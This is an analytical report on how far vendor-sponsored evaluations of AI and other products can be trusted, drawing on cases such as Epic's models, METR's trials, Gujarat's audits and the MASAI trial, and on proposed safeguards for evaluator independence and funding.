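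*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 outside studies of Epic's predictive models, with more than 2.3 million patients. For five models, the review could combine several studies and compare their average result with Epic's figure.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Average in outside studies | Outside studies |
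|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The outside average is lower in every row, but the gap ranges from almost nothing to 0.15. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a fall from 0.77 to 0.62 removes more than half of a model's advantage over chance.

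Some of these gaps have more to do with the patients than with the vendor. At three Duke University hospitals, the readmission model scored 0.76, 0.72 and 0.72 on ordinary inpatients, about what Epic had reported. The average is lower partly because it includes a study of 467 people receiving antibiotics outside hospital, for whom the model scored 0.51. Ranking patients by risk is also harder when all of them are seriously ill. The model that predicts death scored 0.82 among 216,000 older adults but only 0.73 and 0.71 in two groups of cancer patients.

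Differences between patients are a less convincing explanation for the appointments model's score of 0.58, which came from a study of 92,000 ordinary outpatients. Patel and colleagues suggest several other causes, including changes over time and overfitting, in which a model learns patterns specific to the hospitals that supplied its training data. These causes can inflate a vendor's published score even if the vendor chose its test honestly.

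### Two experiments with programmers

Two well-known experiments on AI coding assistants show why it is often premature to blame the vendor when its study disagrees with an independent one. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Programmers with Copilot finished their task 55.8% faster than those without it. In 2025, METR reported that AI tools made experienced programmers about a fifth slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

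| | Copilot experiment | METR's 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 95 recruited programmers | 16 experienced open-source programmers |
| Work | One small web server in JavaScript | 246 tasks from the programmers' own to-do lists |
| Tools | GitHub Copilot | AI tools the programmers chose |
| Published | February 2023 | July 2025 |
| Assigned at random | Programmers | Tasks |
| Effect of AI on speed | 55.8% faster | About a fifth slower |

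The number of participants in the Copilot experiment comes from *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025). The two studies differ in almost every way, and any of these differences could affect the results. An assistant probably helps more with a standard program written from scratch than with a large project the programmer already knows well. *The Role of GitHub Copilot* also reports that ANZ Bank, a customer, found in a six-week experiment that its programmers were 42% faster with Copilot. That is closer to the vendor's result than to METR's, although a bank that has adopted a tool may also want it to succeed.

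METR's two trials also produced very different results, though no vendor ran either of them. The second began in August 2025 and used newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time per task by 18% for programmers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. The estimate for returning programmers had moved by nearly 40 percentage points in about a year, which is about half the difference between METR's first result and GitHub's.

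The second experiment also had problems. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the tools look less useful than they are. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of people who ran several AI agents at once. METR (2025) thought "AI slows down developers" was a poor summary even of the first trial. A much more robust finding, in its view, was that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

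A proper comparison of vendors' studies with independent ones would have to hold the task, people and tools constant. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) held the task constant to compare two models. It gave every participant eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned each of them one of the models. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, and a difference in tasks can't explain that result. The same approach would work for comparing evaluators if a vendor's team and an independent team both ran one agreed task.

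Sponsored and independent results may also differ because they measure different outcomes, in which case both can be right. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that AI tools raised coding productivity, but that only part of the gain showed up in the amount of software produced. With AI agents, one reason was that colleagues spent longer reviewing the code. A vendor that times how fast people write code and a customer that counts finished features could therefore reach different conclusions about the same tool.

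### Bias and its rivals

An average over many studies is better evidence than a single pair, but it doesn't show why sponsored results are more favourable. In University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), Lisa Bero, the senior author of the Cochrane review, called the review "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results. The comparison doesn't establish that, because companies decide which drugs to put through expensive trials and drop many weak ones early. If 64% of the drugs in sponsored trials work, and only 50% of those in independent trials do, completely honest trials would produce roughly Cochrane's ratio of 1.27.

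But better products can't be the whole explanation. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, and found that 90% of the company-funded ones favoured the sponsor's drug. When one company's trials show that drug A beats drug B, and a rival's trials show the opposite, the quality of the drugs can't explain both results. Wolf and colleagues largely rule out the same explanation in education, because they compared both kinds of study on the same programme. The abstract reproduced in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) states that programmes evaluated by their developers "were not simply more effective".

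The stage at which a study takes place is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. A developer usually tests a programme first in a few schools, with its own trainers helping. Independent researchers tend to study it later, when hundreds of schools use it with less help. The early result may be accurate for schools that get as much support as the first ones did. Wolf and colleagues adjusted for differences such as study size, but adjusting for size doesn't account for how often trainers visited.

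Unpublished failures can produce a large gap even if every published study is sound. Suppose a programme has a true effect of 0.10, and the results of many studies vary around that figure with a standard error of 0.10. If the developer withholds the worst 44 of every 100 studies, the remaining 56 average about 0.17, which is 1.7 times the true effect. Wolf and colleagues found the same ratio, along with some evidence that developers leave disappointing studies unpublished more often than independent researchers do. Government and charitable funders normally expect a report whatever the outcome, whereas a company can call a failed trial a pilot and not publish it.

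Whatever gap is left after these explanations comes from choices made within the studies, such as which pupils to count or which test to use. A large experiment could measure it directly:

1. Researchers choose 30 reading apps and recruit 40 schools for each.
2. For each app, they randomly give 20 schools to a team that the vendor selects and pays, and 20 to an independent team.
3. Both teams test the same version of the app in the same school year, with the same amount of help from the vendor's trainers.
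4. The teams register all 60 studies in advance and publish every result.
5. Each team then also analyses the other's data.

Both teams would test the same apps at the same stage in similar schools, and nobody could hide a failure. If the vendors' teams still found larger effects, the cause would have to be how they ran or analysed their studies. The last step separates these two possibilities. If the vendor's team gets a better result than the independent team from the independent team's data, its analysis is responsible. If both teams get better results from the data the vendor's team collected, the cause is how that team ran the study.

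None of the comparisons described here used such a design, and running it in 1,200 schools would be very expensive. For less money, researchers could give one finished dataset to 40 teams, half of them paid by the vendor, and compare their conclusions, though this would measure only bias in the analysis. They could also follow every registered study and count how many sponsored and independent ones are never published.

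### How far to discount a sponsored result

Readers can allow for the gap without knowing its cause. A school comparing reading apps, for example, could divide a developer's effect size by 1.7. If the developer of one app reports an effect of 0.25 and an independent study of another app reports 0.18, the first app's corrected figure is about 0.15, which makes the second app the better choice. This correction is a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known, but 1.7 is an average for school programmes, and the right correction is zero for some studies and much larger than this for others.

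When a study gives only a verdict for or against a product, a favourable verdict is weaker evidence if the study was sponsored, but it is still evidence. In a hypothetical set of 200 products, 100 are good and 100 are bad. Independent studies favour 80 of the good products and 20 of the bad ones, so a product they favour has an 80% chance of being good. Sponsored studies favour 90 of the good products and 37 of the bad ones, for a total of 127 favourable verdicts instead of 100, in line with Cochrane's ratio. A product they favour has a 71% chance of being good, which is less than 80% but well above the 50% chance before any verdict.

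Unfavourable verdicts, by contrast, are more reliable when the study is sponsored. In the same example, sponsored studies reject 10 good products and 63 bad ones, so a rejected product has an 86% chance of being bad, compared with 80% after an independent rejection. A vendor's unfavourable finding about its own product therefore deserves at least as much weight as an outsider's.

The table of Epic's tools is evidence against applying a fixed discount to accuracy scores. Subtracting 0.10 from every score would have made the deterioration model's much too low and the missed-appointment model's too high. It makes more sense to ask whether the vendor's test resembled the buyer's situation, particularly in its patients and its definition of a correct answer. The discount can be smaller if the researchers registered their plan before the study and used a test that the vendor didn't write. It should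 be larger if the vendor could have withheld the result.

Independent averages can also mislead a hospital, since Epic's first sepsis model was nearly useless at one hospital and moderately good at another in the same network. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run such a model silently on their own patients before anyone acts on its alerts. The hospital then doesn't have to guess how much to subtract from the vendor's figure.

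## Arrangements that protect an evaluator's independence

Contracts and laws can prevent some of the bias in sponsored evaluations by removing the vendor's opportunity to cause it, whereas a reader who discounts a sponsored result is correcting for bias after it has occurred. Every such contract or law can be evaded, so a study usually needs several safeguards.

### Registering the plan

A team that registers a study publishes its plan before collecting data. In the plan, the team states which pupils it will count, which test they will take and what it will compare them with. This stops the team, or a vendor advising it, from choosing the most flattering outcome afterwards.

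Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when trial registration became normal, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Registration probably doesn't explain the whole decline, since ordinary treatment also improved, leaving new drugs less room to help.

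A team can get around registration by writing a vague plan ("reading will improve") or by ignoring the plan and hoping that nobody compares it with the report. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared plans with reports for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes correctly. A journal, funder or customer therefore has to check the report against the plan. A vendor can also run private trials first and agree to a registered study only if it expects a good result, so the plan should list every earlier test of the product that the vendor knows about.

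### Fixing the version

Registration is of little use if the vendor changes the product halfway through the study. If the software runs on the evaluator's computer, the evaluator can record a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. For an online product, the contract should name the model, the standing instructions and the filters, and require the vendor to keep them running until the study ends.

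A vendor might still give the evaluator special treatment. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. An evaluator can guard against this by secretly buying an ordinary account and sending it the same questions as the account the vendor provided. If the vendor's account gets 90% of 400 questions right and the ordinary account gets 80%, the gap is too large to be chance.

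A frozen version also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. That would keep a vendor from advertising a good score for a product it no longer sells.

### Having someone else hold the data

If a neutral party, such as a university or a group of hospitals, holds the test cases and returns only scores, the vendor can't train its product on the cases.

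This works best for software that the neutral party can run on its own machines. An online product sends every question to the vendor's servers, so after one test the vendor has all the questions, though not the answers. To guard against this, SecureBio keeps one set of tasks that it shares with nobody and regularly compares models' scores on it with their scores on the rest. It also plants unusual strings of text in its tests so that it can recognise them if they leak. It doesn't give developers the solutions, and it reports only overall scores, so a developer can't tell which tasks its model failed.

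A vendor may need to protect some of its own data, such as the records of how it trained a model. The evaluator's program can analyse such data inside an enclave, a secure computing environment that releases only agreed results. Carly Tryens of the auditing institute AVERI, quoted by MINT Research, calls this a "middle ground between 'share everything' and 'share nothing'". However, an enclave doesn't prove that the vendor supplied complete records.

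### Publishing, redacting and reporting refusals

Broad exceptions weaken an evaluator's right to publish. If the contract lets the vendor remove "confidential information" at any time, the vendor can delay a report indefinitely or remove whatever embarrasses it. A better clause gives the vendor, say, 30 days to list each passage it wants removed and the permitted reason for removing it. The evaluator publishes anything the vendor doesn't list in time, and discloses how many passages were removed and whether its conclusions depend on them.

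In METR's October 2026 assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a much broader right than redacting only for a short list of permitted reasons. Even with such a list, someone has to decide whether a claimed secret is real. A neutral arbitrator who can read the disputed passages would decide this more fairly than the vendor.

Some evaluators accept broader vendor involvement. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay, and Anthropic could then review and edit the summary for inclusion in its own document about the model. METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement. This was far more honest than the handling of Evolv's test report, but readers still can't see which words Anthropic changed. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio avoids this problem by publishing its own report alongside the developer's.

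Readers also need to know what the evaluator asked for and didn't get. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer grant any request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluator that reason. But an evaluator that expects a refusal may stop asking, which would make its published list of refusals misleadingly short. If every evaluator were expected to request the same standard list of items, readers could see when one had not been requested.

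*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for such disclosures that covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, their methods, their access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. A card can't make a study independent, but it puts this information in one place, so a hospital doesn't have to piece it together from footnotes.

### Other business, job offers and retaliation

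An evaluator can receive a fair fee and still have more money at stake in other business with the vendor. According to Stanciuc, Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic's models, is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. The simplest remedy is to ban the evaluator from other significant business with the vendor during the evaluation and for some time before and after it. The ban has to cover the whole corporate group, because a company could otherwise route the business through a subsidiary.

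Independence rules can also cover individual evaluators. Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off evaluations of that company. A cooling-off period bars people from evaluating a recent employer, or from joining a company they have just evaluated. Brundage and colleagues want both restrictions. Cooling-off periods shrink the pool of available experts, which matters because many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. A one-year wait for people who worked on the product, with disclosure for everyone else, seems a reasonable compromise.

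A vendor can retaliate openly by suing an evaluator. Experts at a workshop described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) called for legal protection for outside evaluators, and a contract can include a safe harbour against such suits. A contract can also require the fee to be paid in advance and set a fixed period of access, which the vendor can end early only for a listed breach, such as a leak. Adan and colleagues recommend written, multi-year terms that also cover renewal.

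Even with these protections, a vendor can hire a different evaluator once the contract expires, so an evaluator who wants more work still has a reason to be lenient.

### The open letter of September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published on 18 September 2026, applies many of these safeguards to embedded evaluators. It has five conditions:

1. **Independence.** The evaluator has full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern it, do no other significant business with it, and pay nothing that depends on its findings.
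2. **Several viewpoints.** Each company hosts more than one organisation, covering different risks, and lets evaluators say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions are time-limited and may protect only intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
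4. **Protection from retaliation.** The company doesn't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions or reasonable methods, and their funding is secure even if they reach such conclusions.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and can talk to relevant staff one on one.

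The second condition is one of the best, though it is easy to overlook. If three organisations study the same company, readers can notice when one is much more lenient than the others, which they couldn't do if only one organisation had studied it.

The letter doesn't specify how much other business is "significant", although Accenture's would surely count, or who decides whether a redaction protects a real secret. Many signatories lead organisations that would do the evaluating, so they have a stake in the plan. Academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed in a personal capacity.

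Charnock and colleagues also propose duties that would apply after the evaluators have reported. Without duties like these, a company could host excellent evaluators and ignore their findings. The evaluators would publish detailed findings at least quarterly. The company would name a senior employee to answer for its response, refer serious unresolved problems to its board, and publish which recommendations it accepts and when it will carry them out.

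### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, also from the Forum, covers third-party evaluations in general. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports. SecureBio helped write it and explains how it meets each of the five main conditions.

| Condition | How SecureBio meets it | A remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Tests a version close to the final product, asks for one without safety filters, and says publicly if access was inadequate | The vendor can still refuse |
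| Few conflicts of interest | Discloses funding, accepts none that depends on results, and lets no developer control its work | Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict |
| Analytic autonomy | Chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text of its own reports | Limited access may rule out the best method |
| Transparent methods and results | Publishes the tests, settings, results and period of access | Outsiders can't repeat tests that stay private |
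| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, and says whether this affects the conclusions | Someone has to judge what counts as protected |

SecureBio also gives developers no authority to redact results in order to hide poor performance.

Bak-Coleman thinks the standard's rules on conflicts of interest have many loopholes. The checklist question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the vendor or its direct competitors, so it misses someone who left the vendor last month or has a job offer from it. Scientific journals usually ask about recent ties as well, and *PNAS* covers the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's assessment of Anthropic, where one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic and the correct answer to the checklist question was still "No".

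Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR disclosed more than the checklist required. But a less scrupulous evaluator could have completed the checklist truthfully without disclosing any of it. Adding "or have done so in the past four years, or are discussing doing so" would make the checklist cover most of what it now misses.

Another loophole in AEF-1 is that it bars the vendor under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor, which might want a harsh report. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require disclosure of the stake if Anthropic still holds it. A rule against control by competitors would burden honest evaluators very little.

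### How much assurance an audit gives

Findings from independent evaluators can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company.

| Level | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
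| AAL-2 | Conclusions about the company as a whole, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Conclusions that take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Conclusions that hold even if the company tried to deceive the auditor about something important | Not yet feasible |

Fortune (2026) compares the first level to the limited outside tests that AI companies already allow. Suppose a company states that it monitors everything its internal AI agents do. An auditor at the first level might have to report this as the company's claim. At the second level, the auditor could read a sample of the logs and question the engineers who maintain the system. At the fourth, the auditor would also have to show that nobody had deleted or invented any logs, which is much harder.

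The levels would make it harder for a company to describe a two-week test as a full audit, but they mostly measure how deep an audit goes. A consultant the company favours could, in principle, read every company document and still write a lenient report. Brundage and colleagues address this problem separately. They propose standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model this body on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

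### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported them to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to it and left the other 240 under the existing one.

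The new system changed several things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the limit, which is hard to explain by faulty equipment. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest when the factory wasn't their customer, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

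The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because all of them except the bonus for accuracy were introduced together. The bonus came later, so it can't explain the first year's results. Auditors may have become honest because the factory could no longer dismiss them, because the fee covered the cost of real measurements, or because someone might check their work. A government that copied only the central fund might not get the same results.

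In AI, New York City's hiring audits closely resemble the setting studied, because employers or vendors also choose and pay the auditor, who calculates a figure that a second auditor could check. If the law allowed it, the city could start assigning auditors at random right away. The scheme would also suit scan-reading software, since a second team could run the same version on the same scans.

The Gujarat approach suits the most advanced models less well. Two competent teams can read the same evidence about a model's risks and disagree, so repeating an assessment wouldn't expose dishonesty as clearly as remeasuring a chimney's emissions. Only a few organisations can do the work, so there would be few evaluators to assign at random. The law required Gujarat's factories to have audits, whereas an AI vendor that dislikes its assigned evaluator can usually refuse access. The gain may also be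 smaller, because few markets are as corrupt as one in which auditors miss almost nine in ten violations. But the basic conflict of interest is the same, and AI evaluators are unlikely to be immune to it.

### Who should pay

Someone has to fund the work, and each possible source creates its own problem.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Money is available immediately, and the company causing the cost bears it | Evaluators want to be hired again |
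| A pooled levy on vendors | No evaluator depends on a single company | The industry may control the pool |
| Government | Can fund tests that nobody would buy | Budget cuts and political pressure |
| Philanthropy | No commercial interest in most results | Unpredictable, and donors may own AI shares |
| Insurers | Lose money if the evaluation is too lenient | Ignore failures that lead to no claims |

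Vendors usually pay for evaluations of their own products, and even Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading developers contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund. It describes philanthropic support as too unpredictable and too small to sustain the field. It recommends that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, which would be quick because the Forum already brings the companies together. But the Forum is an industry body, so if it also chose the evaluators, the companies would still have a conflict of interest, though a collective rather than an individual one.

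The Federation of American Scientists proposes a better design, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and finance the system through an industry fee. This is close to the scheme that worked in Gujarat. However, the fee would be opt-in, and vendors with the most to hide would have the strongest reason not to join. If 50 vendors joined at $40,000 each, the fund could pay for 20 audits at $100,000. If the ten with the worst products declined, it could still pay for 16 audits, but none would examine those ten vendors' products. To bring them in, membership would have to carry a benefit such as eligibility for government contracts, or be compulsory.

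Most designs for independent verification organisations rely on licensing. Kalkar and colleagues would have a separate body decide which organisations qualify and keep checking that they do. They also want the organisations to be financially independent of the companies they evaluate without burdening taxpayers, which suggests a levy. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would create a voluntary licence for organisations that prove they are independent of the AI industry and use rigorous methods. Licensing excludes incompetent evaluators, but vendors who can choose freely among 30 licensed ones can still look for the most lenient. Licensing works much better when someone other than the vendor assigns the evaluator.

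Insurers are a less familiar source of funding for AI evaluation, but they already pay for some of the best-known product tests in the United States. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the results. Insurers want these tests to be accurate because they pay for the accidents. This could work for AI products that cause expensive harm, such as a missed tumour that leads to a lawsuit. It would not work for a tutoring app that wastes pupils' time, because wasted time doesn't lead to insurance claims. An insurer that excludes AI altogether also has no reason to pay for tests, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies.

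Government money seems best for funding basic public tests, and a compulsory levy for funding audits of particular companies. In both cases, whether the vendor can influence who receives the money matters more than where the money comes from.

### The audit of pymetrics

Two studies of commercial products show what evaluators and vendors have agreed to in practice. The first concerns pymetrics, an American company whose games employers used to screen job applicants. In one game, players earn money each time they pump up a balloon but lose it if the balloon bursts. The company's software compared applicants' play with that of the employer's successful staff. Before giving an employer a model, pymetrics checked that its impact ratios were at least 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule.

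In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Christo Wilson, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues report an audit of that check by a team from Northeastern University. The auditors examined the company's source code, documents and data to find out whether the software applied the rule and whether an employee could get around it, by accident or on purpose. They concluded that the software worked as pymetrics said.

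Pymetrics paid the university about $104,000 for the audit, regardless of the findings. The auditors could publish any findings after giving pymetrics time to fix serious problems. These terms are better than many that vendors offer. The auditors also had access to source code, which gave them evidence that no applicant or customer could have obtained.

The audit still drew criticism, including from the sociologist Mona Sloane in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* (2021). Critics objected to the payment, to four of the paper's eight authors working for pymetrics, and above all to the audit's narrow scope. The auditors checked a promise the company had made about itself, but not whether the games identify people who are good at the job or whether they disadvantage applicants with disabilities. Software that picked applicants at random would also pass the four-fifths rule, on average, even though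 it would be useless to an employer.

The most serious criticism is that the audit's scope was narrow, because a right to publish the results cannot fix that. The auditors were open about what they had tested, and a narrow audit is better than none. But an employer who hears only that pymetrics "passed an independent audit" will probably assume that it covered much more. Sharing authorship with the company's staff was an avoidable mistake, because the staff could have published their description of the product separately and let the auditors publish the audit under their own names alone.

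### The Swedish mammography trial

The second study, a trial known as MASAI, was more independent and addressed a more useful question. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or one supported by Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10.

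The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the government funded the trial. ScreenPoint mainly supplied the software. The researchers decided how to use the risk scores, tested the software on women who came for ordinary screening, and published the results themselves. The trial still had industry ties, since its lead investigator, Kristina Lång, had disclosed an advisory role at Siemens Healthineers, which makes mammography machines.

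Early results in 2023 were very good for the vendor, ScreenPoint. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. If ScreenPoint had controlled the trial, it could have stopped there. But finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The registered plan therefore used a harder test as the main outcome, the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Screening missed many of these cancers.

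Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. Under the trial's plan, the researchers had to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, so the program narrowly passed. The trial doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers, though a vendor's press release could easily have led with the 12%. The higher share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant, and false alarms were no more common.

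The trial also shows how long a proper evaluation can take. The last women joined in December 2022, and the researchers then waited about two years to count the interval cancers. By the time the results appeared, ScreenPoint was selling newer versions of Transpara. Hospitals can't wait for another trial of 106,000 women each time the vendor issues an update. For a faster check, the researchers could keep the trial's images, run each new version on them and publish the scores, without giving ScreenPoint the images. This wouldn't show how radiologists respond to the new version, but it would show whether the update had made the program worse at finding the same cancers.

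## Measuring a service in which people do part of the work

A customer who sends an invoice, a recording or a scan to a hybrid service usually can't see whether a program or one of the vendor's workers produced the result. An evaluator who tests such a service as though it were software can learn how good the results are, but not how good the AI is or what the service would cost with ten times as many customers.

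### How vendors divide the work

Suppose a vendor reads invoices for other businesses and returns the amounts due. Its AI might attempt every invoice and give each answer a confidence score. The vendor would then deliver the answers above a certain score and pass the rest to a worker. Or a worker might check the AI's draft before the customer receives it. The worker may retype half of the draft or approve it in two seconds.

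A worker can also check the answer after delivery. If the AI made a mistake, the customer gets the mistake first and a correction later. A service that corrects errors overnight could be 85% accurate at noon and 95% accurate the next morning, so the evaluator has to state when it recorded each answer.

In the extreme case, people do all the work while the customer believes an AI does it. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) calls this "artificial intelligence impersonation". It also describes people who verify an AI's output and people who prepare the AI, for example by labelling training data. Preparation alone doesn't make a service hybrid, because a finished model would give the same answers if the people who prepared it stopped work. For example, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors read ChatGPT users' conversations to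 help OpenAI improve its models. These contractors influence later versions of ChatGPT, but they don't write the replies that users get.

In a hybrid service, the vendor controls the workers and can quickly replace many of them with software without telling anyone. A product used by the customer's own staff is not a hybrid service. The nurses who received Epic's sepsis alerts, for example, worked for the hospital, which could train them and watch how they responded.

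When a customer's employee uses an AI tool, the main question is usually whether the tool helps. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a trial that randomized, case by case, whether a judge saw a program's recommendation about a defendant awaiting trial. This design lets researchers compare the judge alone, the judge with the program, and the program alone. Replacing the judge with an algorithm made the decisions worse. A court or a hospital can run such a trial itself because it controls what its staff see, but in a hybrid service only the vendor can run one.

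### Calculating the AI's accuracy

The accuracy of a hybrid service is a weighted average. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, split the errors of a system that passes jobs to people into the AI's part and the people's part. The same split applies to accuracy, with h as the human share:

observed accuracy = (1 − h) × AI accuracy on the jobs it keeps + h × accuracy on the jobs workers handle

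Suppose an evaluator finds that the invoice service is right 94% of the time and knows that its workers are right 97% of the time. The AI's accuracy still depends on h. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 invoices, assuming that the AI alone would get half of the passed-on invoices right.

| | Human share 30% | Human share 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices that workers handle | 300 | 700 |
| Correct answers from workers | 291 | 679 |
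| Invoices that the AI keeps | 700 | 300 |
| Correct answers from the AI | 649 (about 93%) | 261 (87%) |
| Passed-on invoices the AI would get right | 150 | 350 |
| Accuracy without workers | about 80% | about 61% |

A customer would see the same 94% in both cases. They would also see 94% if h were 95%, even though the AI would then be right on only 37% of the few invoices it kept. Testing more invoices can't solve this problem, because the outputs don't show h.

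Even an evaluator who knows h can estimate the AI's accuracy less precisely than the service's. With 400 test invoices, the margin of error on the service's 94% is about 2.3 percentage points. Calculating the AI's accuracy means dividing by 1 − h, which increases the margin to 3.3 points if h is 30% and to almost 8 points if h is 70%. A small error in the workers' assumed accuracy can also change the estimate substantially. If h is 70% and the workers are right 95% of the time instead of 97%, the AI's accuracy on the invoices it keeps is about 92%, not 87%.

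The formula is harder to interpret when workers edit the AI's drafts, because the 97% then measures the AI and the worker together. A worker editing a good draft may do better than the worker or the AI would alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs an example in which the person and the machine would each be right half the time, but a prediction that combined their information would be right more often. A worker may also approve a plausible mistake that he would not have made himself. In either case, the 97% doesn't show how well the workers would do without the AI.

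### Why the workers get the hardest jobs

An AI with 93% accuracy on the invoices it handles itself could plausibly get only half of the others right, because it sends people the invoices where its confidence is lowest, such as those with handwriting, stains or two different totals.

Palomba and colleagues measured the effect of this selection on public datasets that included people's answers. In one dataset of everyday images and another of possible hate speech, people were about 2 points more accurate than the AI over all cases. On the tenth of cases that the system would pass on first, they were 27 and 30 points more accurate. In a dataset of galaxy photographs, however, the AI was more accurate than people overall, and the researchers found no statistically reliable advantage for people even on that tenth. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a worker improves the answer and has to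 compare the accuracy of people and the AI in each service.

Vendors who ignore this selection will make overly optimistic forecasts. Suppose a worker costs $2 per invoice and the AI costs 2 cents. At a human share of 30%, the average invoice costs 62 cents, and halving the share to 15% would cut this to 32 cents. If the vendor expects the AI to do as well on the extra invoices as on those it already keeps, it will forecast an overall accuracy of about 93%. But if the AI gets only 70% of them right, which is still better than its average for passed-on work, overall accuracy falls to 90%, even if the workers stay at 97% on the rest.

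Growth can also lower the service's accuracy. If a worker can handle 100 invoices a day, a service that receives 10,000 invoices a day and sends 30% of them to people needs 30 workers. At 100,000 invoices a day, it needs 300. Until the vendor has hired and trained the other 270, it has to make customers wait or let the AI process more of the difficult invoices.

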